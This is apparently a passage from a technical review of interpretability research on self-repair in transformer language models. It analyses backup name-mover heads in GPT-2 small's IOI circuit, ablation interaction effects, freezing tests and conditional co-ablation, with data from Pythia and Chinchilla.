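| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Varied |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. One head at a time, they substituted the head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the routes to the logits that pass through no other head. This sharply lowered the margin for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and raised it for 10.7 and 11.10.

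"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the name movers copy names by applying each head's weights to the representation of a name and checking whether that name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test 98% of the time when the sign of their output was flipped. The paper speculates that these negative heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake greatly increases the training loss.

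### How group removal revealed the backups

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any other name movers. They removed the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits.

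They then repeated the search for direct effects in the damaged model and found other heads contributing to the right answer. They labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suspected that dropout during training had caused the redundancy, but the Hydra study later found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, Wang's team chose the eight heads because each had an effect of more than 2% on the margin after the name movers were removed, a cutoff Wang's team called arbitrary. This cutoff measures how much a head contributes after the removal, not how much its contribution has grown. A head can therefore get the label even if it contributes the same amount before and after the removal.

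Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot change their output in response to the loss of the name movers. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so they do not receive the name movers' output. Their effect on the margin can change only if later layers or the final normalisation treat their output differently.

The other six did not all behave alike in the intact model either. Wang and colleagues found that four of the full eight closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended mostly to the first mention of the wrong name, and one attended mostly to its second mention.

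Group removal also exposed a weakness in the usual way of checking a circuit, which is to remove everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit with no backups and no negative name movers. Its margin was within 0.1 logits of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The smaller circuit's gaps became clear only when they removed the same group of heads from both it and the full model, and the full model did much better.

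The 26-head circuit is incomplete too. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the intact margin. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and they could not explain most of the sets.

### Removing the name movers and the backups together

Gong and colleagues measured the joint effect on prompts from one template, where the intact margin was 2.57 logits. They replaced the removed outputs with zeros.

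| Heads removed | Sum of single-head effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single-head effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was about equal to the sum, so the number of heads does not explain the excess.

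The eleven heads could also interact within each group. Treating each group as one component isolates the interaction between the groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72 logits. Within each group, the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the heads' individual effects, so the excess damage comes from removing heads from both groups at once.

Erramilli ran the same test on one template, using averages as replacements. Removing the name movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name by 0.463 logits, removing the backups reduced it by 0.350, and removing both reduced it by 1.869, an interaction of +1.055. If the lead were 1.5 logits in the intact model, additive effects would leave it at about 0.69 after both removals. The measured joint effect would instead put the wrong name ahead by 0.37.

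Erramilli then repeated the experiment, with both averages and zeros, on the eight prompt conditions from the four sentence frames and two name orders. The table shows these results alongside those of the two single-template experiments. The first row is from Gong and colleagues, and the others are from Erramilli. The two entries marked with an asterisk are derived from other figures that Erramilli reports.

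| Prompts and replacement | Δ(name movers) | Δ(backups) | Δ(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, zeros | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.30 | +0.72 |
| One template, averages | 0.463 | 0.350 | 1.869 | +1.055 |
| Eight conditions, averages | 0.304 | | | +1.08* |
| Eight conditions, zeros | −0.12* | | | +1.268 |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies add up the effects. Gong and colleagues get their ratio of 1.9 by dividing the joint damage by the sum of eleven single-head effects, while Erramilli divides it by the sum of two group effects. If both use group effects, the joint damage on a single template is 2.2 times the sum in Gong and colleagues' study and 2.3 times in Erramilli's.

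The result also depends on what replaces the ablated heads' outputs. On the same eight conditions, replacing the name movers' outputs with averages lowers the margin by 0.304 logits, while replacing them with zeros appears to raise it slightly. The choice of prompts has an effect of similar size, since replacing with zeros lowered the margin by 0.28 on one template but raised it slightly across eight conditions.

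The effect of removing the name movers alone is the least stable figure because it is a small difference between two large quantities. Gong and colleagues found that the three heads directly contribute 2.52 logits to the margin. Removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28, so changes elsewhere must restore about 2.24. If another template or replacement made those changes 15% larger, removing the name movers would increase the margin.

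The choice of prompts to average over also affects what information an ablation leaves in place. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would preserve anything those prompts share, including the fact that one name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts without a repeated name. Erramilli averaged over ordinary IOI prompts from the same template. This probably matters less for name movers, whose output depends mainly on which name they copy, than for duplicate-token heads.

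The interaction between the name movers and the backups is positive in all four rows, with a 95% interval of 1.013 to 1.558 in the last. Its size varies by less than a factor of two across the rows, even though the effect of removing the name movers alone changes sign. The finding that each group matters more once the other is gone is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how much the model depends on the name movers.

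### The larger interaction with the negative name movers

The negative name movers interact even more strongly with the name movers than the backups do. With averages as replacements, the interaction is +1.830 (95% interval 1.569 to 2.076), compared with about +1.08 for the backups. Erramilli found the same order in all eight conditions, with averages and with zeros. Group size does not explain the difference, because the interaction per pair of heads is also larger for the negative name movers than for the backups, 6.8 times as large with averages and 5.3 times as large with zeros.

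This is the counterweight pattern described earlier. Removing the two negative name movers raises the margin by 2.270 logits in the intact model, but by only 0.44 after the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers therefore eliminates a large vote for "Mary" and most of the push against it.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same dependence with resampling. Removing head 10.7 from the intact model raised the margin by 1.25 logits. After the name movers were removed, removing 10.7 lowered the margin by 0.27, so the head had changed from harmful to helpful. Wang and colleagues had seen this reversal in 2022. In Erramilli's experiment, the two negative name movers together became much less harmful but did not become helpful, perhaps because head 11.10 behaves differently or because the replacements differ.

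The interaction with the negative name movers is also more useful for predicting the effect of ordinary combinations of removals. Erramilli removed 239 combinations of heads from the three groups on one template and tried to predict the margin. A model with a separate dose curve for each group but no interactions was off by 0.386 logits on average. Adding an interaction between name movers and backups reduced the error to 0.377, while adding one between name movers and negative name movers instead reduced it to 0.259. Erramilli attributes the small gain from the backups to the choice of combinations, few of which came close to removing both the name movers and the backups entirely.

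The three-way term reported earlier is positive, so the interaction between two groups grows when the third is missing. Without the negative name movers, the interaction between name movers and backups would rise from about 1.08 to 1.40 with averages, and from 1.27 to 1.87 with zeros. One possible reason is that the negative name movers also counteract what the backups copy. Removing the backups then removes their votes but also reduces this counteraction, which makes the backups look less important than they are.

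The earlier parts of the circuit interact in the opposite direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each duplicate-token, induction and previous-token head. All 36 interactions were negative, as expected when one head relays information to another, and the strongest was −0.503. The same S-inhibition heads had positive interactions with both negative name movers. For example, removing head 8.6 halved the harm each one did, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits for 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for 11.10. The sign of an S-inhibition head's interaction therefore depends on which head it is paired with, so none of these heads can be described simply as "redundant" or "essential".

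### The eight backups one at a time

Group totals cannot show which backups respond to the loss of the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts to measure the effect of removing each backup from the intact model, and the backup's interaction with the three name movers as a group. The sum of the two is the effect of removing that backup once the name movers are gone.

| Head | What it attends to | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name movers | Interaction |
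|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Both names equally | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Both names equally | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Second mention of the wrong name | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
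| 11.2 | First mention of the wrong name | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |

Heads 10.10 and 10.1 behave like additive voters, each contributing about 0.1 logits whether or not the name movers are present. Head 9.0 has almost no effect in either state. Head 9.7 makes the largest contribution of the eight in both states, but its contribution barely changes. The results for 9.0 and 9.7 fit the layer order, which prevents these two heads from responding to the name movers.

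Head 10.2 fits the usual idea of a backup, contributing little at first and six times as much after the ablation. Heads 10.6 and 11.9 also become more important, but by less than 0.1 logits each. Gong and colleagues separately found that the direct contribution of 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits after they removed the name movers, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero.

Head 11.2 accounts for more than half of the total. In the intact model it pushes towards the wrong name, so removing it improves the margin by 0.36 logits. After the name movers are removed, it pushes towards the right name by 0.24 logits. More than half of this 0.60 change comes from the head no longer pushing towards the wrong name, and the rest is new support for the right one.

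The eight interactions add up to about 1.06 logits, close to Erramilli's figures for the whole group. The match may be partly luck, because the sum ignores interactions among the backups. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for 81% of the sum. The four heads that most resemble name movers account for only 10%, so resemblance to the lost heads poorly predicts which heads will make up for them.

The name movers may still affect a head whose interaction with them is small. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed only head 9.9, the effect of 10.10 grew by 0.050 logits, but when they removed all three name movers it fell slightly, possibly because opposing influences cancelled out. Head 11.2 showed the reverse pattern, with an interaction of +0.008 for 9.9 alone and +0.596 for all three name movers. A researcher who tested 11.2 only against 9.9, the strongest name mover, would have concluded that the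 two were independent.

A head's overall interaction with the rest of the network also does not identify its partners. In a run where every other head received a prompt with unrelated names, restoring the correct output of head 10.10 gained 0.481 logits. Removing that head from an intact run lost only 0.113 logits. The direct test against the name movers rules them out as the main cause of this gap, even though the gap resembles what a backup for them would produce.

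The list of eight backups may also omit heads that do respond. Gong and colleagues searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and copy it. The three with the largest direct contributions were the three known name movers. Five others contributed weakly. Three of these were on the list of backups, but heads 11.1 and 11.6 were not. After the researchers removed the name movers, removing one of these five lowered the margin by 0.197 logits on average, while removing a comparable head from the same layer slightly raised it. These are averages over the five, so they are weaker evidence about 11.1 and 11.6 individually.

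### The heads outside the circuit

The largest reversal involves the 118 heads outside the circuit. In separate tests, Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed these heads, the 26 circuit heads, and all 144 heads. They removed each head by replacing its output with its output on a prompt with unrelated names.

| Heads removed | Drop in the margin |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
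| All 144 | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Removing the other heads causes a loss of 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact but a gain of 1.08 when the circuit is also removed, which gives an interaction of −2.52.

When all 144 heads carry information from a different prompt, none of them indicates which name is right, so the margin should be close to zero. The drop of 3.68 is consistent with this, because Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 on the same kind of prompts. Removing only the circuit lowers the margin by more than that, which suggests that the remaining heads push the output toward the wrong name, perhaps because it occurs twice in the prompt. Removing those heads as well removes this bias and returns the margin to about zero.

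The negative interaction is therefore not evidence of a relay between the circuit and the rest of the model. Nor is it an artifact of the scale, because an effect that changes direction still does so under any monotone rescaling of the averages.

The effect of removing the outside heads depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.46 logits when they kept the circuit and removed everything else, compared with 1.44 here. They used averages instead of outputs from a single prompt and treated the same head at different token positions as separate units.

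### Where the repair comes from

The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues recorded before and after removing the name movers show where the lost logits came back.

| Source | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

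The eight backup heads tripled their contribution but supplied only about half of the repair. The other half came from the remaining heads, whose combined contribution to the right answer went from negative to slightly positive. Each run used its own normalisation factor, which may have rescaled these figures, but dividing by a positive number cannot change a contribution's sign on any given prompt.

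The 133 remaining heads include the two negative name movers. Gong and colleagues do not report how much of the change came from them, but the interactions make them the most likely source of most of it. In the data from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the interactions of head 10.7 and the eight backups with the name movers add up to about 2.6 logits. About 1.6 of this comes from 10.7 and 11.2 no longer doing harm, and the remaining 1.0 from heads that begin to help or help more. These shares are rough because the interactions may overlap and the total leaves out 11.10, the other negative name mover.

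Much of the self-repair in this circuit therefore seems to be *released suppression*, in which heads that had suppressed the right name do so less once the name movers stop promoting it. Among the heads labelled as backups, some, such as 10.10 and 10.1, contribute a steady amount, while 10.2 contributes more when the name movers are ablated and 11.2 reverses the direction of its effect.

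## How can one tell that a part changed its behaviour and did not merely keep voting?

The most direct way is to remove A while *freezing* B, that is, holding it at the output it had in the intact network. If the margin falls further than it did when B was free to respond, B's response was restoring part of the loss. If it falls by the same amount, B either kept its output or changed it in a way that did not affect the margin. Adding this run to the four of the joint test separates the part of the interaction due to repair by B from the part that would exist even if B never responded.

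Recording B's output with and without A is also informative, but it doesn't measure how a change in that output affects the model's answer. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the output vectors of the eight known backups grew about 15% longer on average, compared with less than 1% for random heads. A longer vector may not favour the right answer, and later components may cancel what it adds.

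### The fifth run

Suppose A comes before B in the network. Let Y(a,b) be the margin when A and B produce their intact outputs, a and b. Let 0 stand for the output of a removed component, whatever value replaces it, and let b′ be the output B produces when A is removed.

| Run | Margin |
|---|---|
| Intact | Y(a,b) |
| Without A | Y(0,b′) |
| Without B | Y(a,0) |
| Without either | Y(0,0) |
| Without A, with B frozen | Y(0,b) |

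Substituting the first four margins into the definition of the interaction gives

I(A,B) = Y(0,b′) + Y(a,0) − Y(a,b) − Y(0,0).

Adding and subtracting the fifth margin, Y(0,b), splits this into two terms:

I(A,B) = [Y(0,b′) − Y(0,b)] + [Y(0,b) − Y(0,0) − Y(a,b) + Y(a,0)].

The left bracket is the *repair* by B, the margin that B's change of output restores. The right bracket is the *passive interaction*, which compares the value of B's intact output without A, Y(0,b) − Y(0,0), with its value when A is present, Y(a,b) − Y(a,0). B's output is the same in both cases, so any difference must arise in whatever reads the outputs of A and B.

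The split gives the following results for the six small networks described earlier.

| Network | Margin without A | Same, with B frozen | Repair | Passive interaction | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 3 | 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Counterweight | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Duplicate signals | 3 | 3 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Relay | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Silent backup | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

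The fifth run separates the duplicate signals from the backup, which the joint test could not do. In the relay, the repair is negative, because a frozen B still carries A's signal and so prevents the damage.

Freezing does not distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because in both cases B's change of output raises the margin by 1 logit. A researcher also needs to know whether B helped or harmed the answer in the intact network. As Ahmad and colleagues argue, a changed output may only mean that a counterweight, which already opposed the answer, now opposes it less.

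The fifth run can also reveal repair when the interaction is zero. For example, if the backup network gains a later component that writes half the product of A's and B's outputs, the intact margin becomes 5. Removing either A or B lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4, as if each were an independent vote of 2 logits. But without A, the margin is 3 when B is free and 2 when B is frozen. B therefore repairs 1 logit, and a passive interaction of −1 cancels this repair in the total interaction.

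If A and B are in the same layer, B never receives A's output, so b′ equals b. The fifth run should then match the run without A, which is a useful check on the code. Any interaction between such components is passive with respect to B, including the large one between two rows of the same layer in DNABERT-2.

### When other components respond too

The equation holds in any network because it only adds and subtracts five measured margins, but it is harder to interpret if other components can also respond. In the earlier example, a third component, C, adds 1 logit only when A and B are both missing. B never changes its output, so its repair is zero and the whole interaction of −1 counts as passive, even though C is actively compensating. "Passive" therefore describes only B, not the whole network.

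A researcher could also freeze C, which would remove the interaction in this example. But in the network with duplicate signals, freezing every later component would also freeze the one that reads both signals, and so remove the passive interaction of +2. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which components are candidates for compensation and which only read their outputs.

Freezing every later head and MLP does not remove all self-repair. Rushing and Nanda did this after ablating a head. When they left the normalisation factor free, the output recovered a noticeable part of the loss compared with a run where they froze the factor too. No later head or MLP had changed its output, so this part of the repair was not compensation in the sense used here.

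If B is a group, all its members should be frozen in the same run. Adding up the losses from freezing them one at a time can give the wrong total, because freezing one member may cause another to respond more.

Gupta and colleagues froze groups of heads in six Pythia models on the IOI task. They first damaged the heads that retrieve the right name, which removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They identified the *responders*, the smallest set of other heads that accounted for 90% of the positive response among attention heads. They excluded copy-suppression heads. These heads, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict.

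They chose the responders on one set of prompts and froze them on 2,000 others. In another condition, they also froze each model's two strongest copy-suppression heads. The table gives the results in logits, to two decimal places. A negative fall means the margin rose.

| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in margin, all heads free | Responders frozen | Responders and copy-suppression heads frozen |
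|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing the responders increased the damage in every model, by 0.10 to 0.84 logits, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. Independent voting cannot explain this, because freezing a head has no effect if its output would have stayed the same anyway.

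The 1B model shows how one response can hide another. Its attention heads outside the copy-suppression group together added 1.106 logits after the damage, and a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response. Yet freezing that head lowered the margin by only 0.101 logits. Freezing the two copy-suppression heads as well lowered it by 1.041. Most likely, the single head normally restores so much of the name's signal that the copy-suppression heads keep suppressing the name as before. When that head is frozen, they suppress the name less, and the margin recovers anyway.

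In the 12B model, the net response of the attention heads was 0.071 logits, but freezing 34 responders caused a drop of 0.297 logits. The net figure includes heads whose changes hurt the answer, while Gupta and colleagues selected the frozen heads because their changes helped. They suggest that many such changes cancel out in larger models, but they did not test this. A small net response is therefore weak evidence that a network did not compensate.

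To check whether the responders were reacting to the missing signal itself, they also removed the retrieval heads' output only from the responders' input, leaving it in place for every other component. The responders' contributions then barely changed or fell slightly, whereas a full ablation raised them. These heads therefore seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the network and not directly to the retrieval heads, so A and B can interact without being directly connected.

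### Frozen values may be unnatural

B computed its intact output while A was present. Putting that output into a network without A creates a combination that the model never produces by itself, which may disrupt later layers. Li and Janson call this kind of harm spoofing, and it would look like lost repair.

Freezing may itself have caused some of the damage in the Pythia results. With both groups of heads frozen, the damage at 2.8B was 1.770 logits, about twice the direct contribution lost from the retrieval heads. The damage also exceeded the lost contribution in the two larger models and, by 0.02 logits, in the 1B model. If freezing had only prevented repair, the damage would not have exceeded the lost contribution. Either the remaining components did worse without the retrieval heads or the frozen outputs gave them misleading input, and the experiment does not show which.

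Gupta and colleagues included two controls for such problems. They froze heads that hardly responded, to see what the procedure does by itself, and they replaced intact outputs with identical copies, which should change nothing. They also remeasured the retrieval heads' lost contribution in every condition. In the 1.4B model, this loss shrank from 0.756 to 0.707 logits when they froze the responders, because they had only weakened one retrieval head, which could still react to changes in earlier layers.

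As another check, a sixth run keeps A intact but gives B the output b′ that it would have produced without A. The gain, Y(a,b′) − Y(a,b), measures the value of B's change while A is still present. In the backup network, the gain is 1 logit, the same as the repair. In the version with the added product, it is 2 logits instead of 1, so the value of B's change depends on whether A is present. If the two measurements agree, it is less likely that one odd combination produced the result.

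Both measurements have names in causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that bypasses it. Here the treatment is the presence of A, the baseline is its absence, and the intermediate variable is B. With the signs reversed, the repair is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect, and the sixth run gives their natural indirect effect. They prove that the two differ by an interaction, so a single number can describe how much of an effect passes through B only if that interaction is zero.

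### Conditional co-ablation

The freezing test needs a suspect. If a researcher knows the main components of a circuit but not their backups, *conditional co-ablation* can produce a list of candidates. Gong and colleagues developed the method, which compares the effect of removing each candidate before and after the main components are gone. It works as follows for a set of main components, S, and a candidate, u:

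1. Run the network intact and save the logits for the whole vocabulary.
2. Remove u alone and record how much each logit changes.
3. Remove all of S together and save the new logits.
4. Remove S and u together and record how much each logit changes from step 3.
5. Measure the size of both sets of changes, and subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4.

The size of a set of logit changes v is

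E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. In other words, it is a weighted variance, so a shift that affects all logits equally counts as zero. The method needs no right answer, since it measures changes in the whole output.

If only two answers are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the size of an effect is p(1 − p) times the square of the change in the margin. In the backup network, the effect of removing B grows from 1 to 2 logits, so B's score is 3p(1 − p). Squaring can be misleading because it removes the sign. In the measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, head 11.2 switches from harming the answer to helping it, but the size of its effect shrinks. It would therefore get a negative score based on the margin alone, even though it interacts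 with the name movers more than any other backup does. Its score over the whole vocabulary could be different.

### Why the intact network may not be enough

The proof that a backup can be invisible in the intact network uses a very small example. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is not. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and the logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

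where w is some direction in the logits that changes the model's prediction. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula at all.

While S is present, the factor (1 − q) that multiplies b is zero, so removing b or changing it slightly has no effect. The same is true of n. The two components therefore match in activation, in the output's sensitivity to them and in the effect of removing them, so no score based on these three measurements can distinguish them. Once S is removed, q is 0 and b supplies all of w. Removing b then eliminates that contribution, while removing n still has no effect.

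By the definitions used here, this backup does not compensate. Its activation is 1 before and after the removal of S, and only the component that reads it behaves differently. If w equals 1 logit, the five runs give a repair of 0 and a passive interaction of +1, the same pattern as the duplicate signals. So the proof contains a component whose effect grows although its output never changes. Conditional co-ablation detects that growth, but only freezing or recording the output can show whether the component responded.

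The earlier result that one extra condition picks up interactions of every order follows from a cancellation. Suppose S consists of A and B, and the candidate is C. The effect of removing C once A and B are gone is Δ(ABC) − Δ(AB). Writing each joint effect as a sum of single effects and interactions, every term without C occurs in both and cancels. This leaves

Δ(ABC) − Δ(AB) = Δ(C) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C).

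Subtracting Δ(C), the effect of removing C from the intact network, leaves all the interactions that link C to A and B. The same cancellation works for a set of any size. However, interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a head's effect may show no growth even if the head depends on several members of S.

### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They used the three name movers as S and ranked the other 141 heads. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

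Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. AtP*, a gradient-based estimate, was the best of the competing methods that scored each head from the intact network. It reached 0.665 in the paper's detailed comparison and 0.815 in its summary table, so conditional co-ablation has a clear advantage with either figure. The top of its ranking was less impressive, with four of the eight known backups in the first eight places and six in the first 20.

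Most of the improvement came from subtracting each head's effect before the removal of S from its effect afterwards. Ranking heads by the size of the later effect alone scored only 0.758. Applying the same subtraction to AtP* raised its score to 0.938. Adding up only the pairwise interactions scored 0.927, so higher-order interactions mattered little here, but this took 567 runs instead of 283.

The result also depended on removing the right heads. The 16 matched sets described earlier, which did similar damage at similar depths, gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Using the S-inhibition heads as S gave 0.688. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. One name mover alone gave 0.94. The method therefore works better with an incomplete set than with one that includes unrelated heads, but a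 researcher must supply the set because the method cannot find it.

Changes in normalisation were not responsible. With the normalisation factors fixed at their intact values throughout the network, the score rose to 0.983. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads became negative.

Real backups are also easier to find than the proof suggests. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity in the intact network varied with that of the name movers, and this scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name scored 0.96. These results don't contradict the proof, which covers only scores based on the three measurements listed above, but they show that these particular backups can be detected before anything is removed.

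The list of known backups is an imperfect standard because some of its heads appear to be steady voters, so a high score shows only that the method reproduces the list.

### Freezing the recovered heads

Gong and colleagues therefore also used the freezing test. They removed the name movers, froze the outputs of eight heads at the final position to their values in the intact model, and measured how much further the margin fell.

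| Eight frozen heads | Further loss in logits | Known backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top of the conditional co-ablation ranking | 0.90 | 4 |
| Largest effects after removal of the name movers | 0.03 | 1 |
| Highest AtP* scores | 1.36 | 0 |
| Most closely active with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

In the fifth run of the joint test on this circuit, freezing the backups with the name movers removed lowered the margin from 2.29 logits to 1.72, a loss of 0.57. The interaction of +0.72 between the two groups therefore consists of 0.57 logits of repair and 0.15 logits of passive interaction. Most of the extra damage from removing both groups seems to come from backups that had changed their output.

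The remaining 0.15 is too small to interpret with confidence. The freezing loss had a standard deviation of 0.09 across the four sets of prompts, and the random heads' losses had a standard deviation of 0.37. The passive part could also include responses by other heads. Freezing the backups blocked about 1.11 logits of growth in their direct contribution, but the resulting loss was only 0.57, so something else probably accounted for part of the difference. The negative name movers are likely candidates.

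The other rows of the table show that a freezing loss is not a share of a fixed total. The AtP* selection contained no known backups, yet freezing it caused more than twice the loss of freezing all eight known backups. Counterweights may explain such results, because a frozen counterweight keeps pushing at full strength against a signal that is no longer there. Gong and colleagues found a case of this when they ranked heads by the growth in their direct contributions. The top eight repeatedly included negative name mover 10.7, and freezing those eight caused a loss of 1.62 logits. A large loss shows that the heads' responses mattered, but not that those heads took over the name movers' function.

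They also removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the known backups, and compared the resulting margins. When conditional co-ablation selected the heads, the two margins differed by 0.99 logits on average. With randomly selected heads they differed by 1.24, so the heads selected by conditional co-ablation were only modestly better substitutes for the known backups than random heads.

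To test the score more widely, Gong and colleagues removed a main set, froze the remaining heads one at a time and recorded the further loss for each, which is the repair term from the five-run equation. They did this for four sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each with three kinds of prompt, and measured the score and the repair on different prompts.

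The score and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was about 0.20 for the name movers and the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. Some disagreement is expected, because the score combines repair with passive interaction, ignores signs and covers the whole vocabulary. Still, with a correlation this low, a head's score is a poor predictor of how much repair it performs.

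A further test covered eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B, on copying repeated sequences. Removing four induction heads and ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four and ten random heads. Choosing the ten heads with AtP* did about as well on average, with a ratio of 6.9 compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. These ratios do not show that the chosen heads had compensated, because heads that were already important before the induction heads were removed would also raise them.

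For a single circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, freezing each head in turn may be simpler. This takes about half as many runs as conditional co-ablation and measures repair directly. But it can miss a head if another head takes over its role as soon as it is frozen, as seems to have happened in Pythia-1B, so the most promising heads should also be frozen together.

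## Does compensation switch on after a loss, or was it at work all along?

Most of the compensation that researchers have traced to particular components was already at work before the ablation. Those components respond to the strength of an earlier signal even in the intact network, and ablation weakens that signal. But the evidence covers few tasks and few ablation strengths, and it does not rule out backups that stay inactive until a signal is nearly gone.

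Both possibilities count as active compensation, because B's output changes either way. The weights are the same before and after an ablation, so B follows a rule the network already contained. The dispute is over whether this rule makes B respond to every weakening of A's signal or only once the loss passes a threshold.

### One function with two names

Suppose A normally writes a₀ and an ablation lowers its output to a. A backup that contributes b₀ in the intact network and makes up a share g of any shortfall writes

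b₀ + g(a₀ − a).

A counterweight writes a constant minus a share of A's current output:

c − ga.

Multiplying out the first expression gives (b₀ + ga₀) − ga, which is the second expression with c = b₀ + ga₀, so the two are the same function. In the six small networks described earlier, the backup writes 2 − 0.5a and the counterweight writes −0.5a, which differ only in the constant. That constant determines whether B helps or harms the answer while A is intact, but deleting A raises B's contribution by ga₀ in both cases.

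The silent backup responds differently. The table shows how much B's contribution changes in these networks as A's output falls from 2 to 0.

| A's output | Linear backup | Counterweight | Silent backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (intact) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 0 (deleted) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A deletion gives only the values in the first and last rows, where all three columns agree. At the intermediate doses, the first two networks follow a straight line, while the third stays flat at first and then rises.

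Averaging over prompts can hide this difference. If the silent backup's threshold were spread evenly between 0 and 2 across prompts, its average response would match the linear backup's column exactly. A straight line in the averages is therefore weaker evidence of a linear backup than a straight line on each prompt.

### Two toy functions from the Hydra study

McGrath and colleagues illustrated the two possibilities with simple functions. An early component normally writes x = u, where u is the input, and a later component adds f, so the output is x + f. In *erasure*, f is always −x. In *self-repair*, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. Deleting x leaves the output unchanged in both cases. Halving x also leaves the output unchanged in erasure, but changes it from u to 1.5u in self-repair.

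| Early component writes | Erasure: f | Erasure: output | Self-repair: f | Self-repair: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (intact) | −u | 0 | 0 | u |
| u/2 | −u/2 | 0 | u | 1.5u |
| 0 (deleted) | 0 | 0 | u | u |

The self-repair function overshoots at the half dose because it replaces the whole signal while half of it is still there. It also needs its own access to u to compute what the early component should have written, whereas erasure needs only the early component's output.

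McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of response in their Chinchilla model. After an ablation, later attention layers contributed more and late MLP layers erased less. Attention layers accounted for the larger share of the response after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLP layers.

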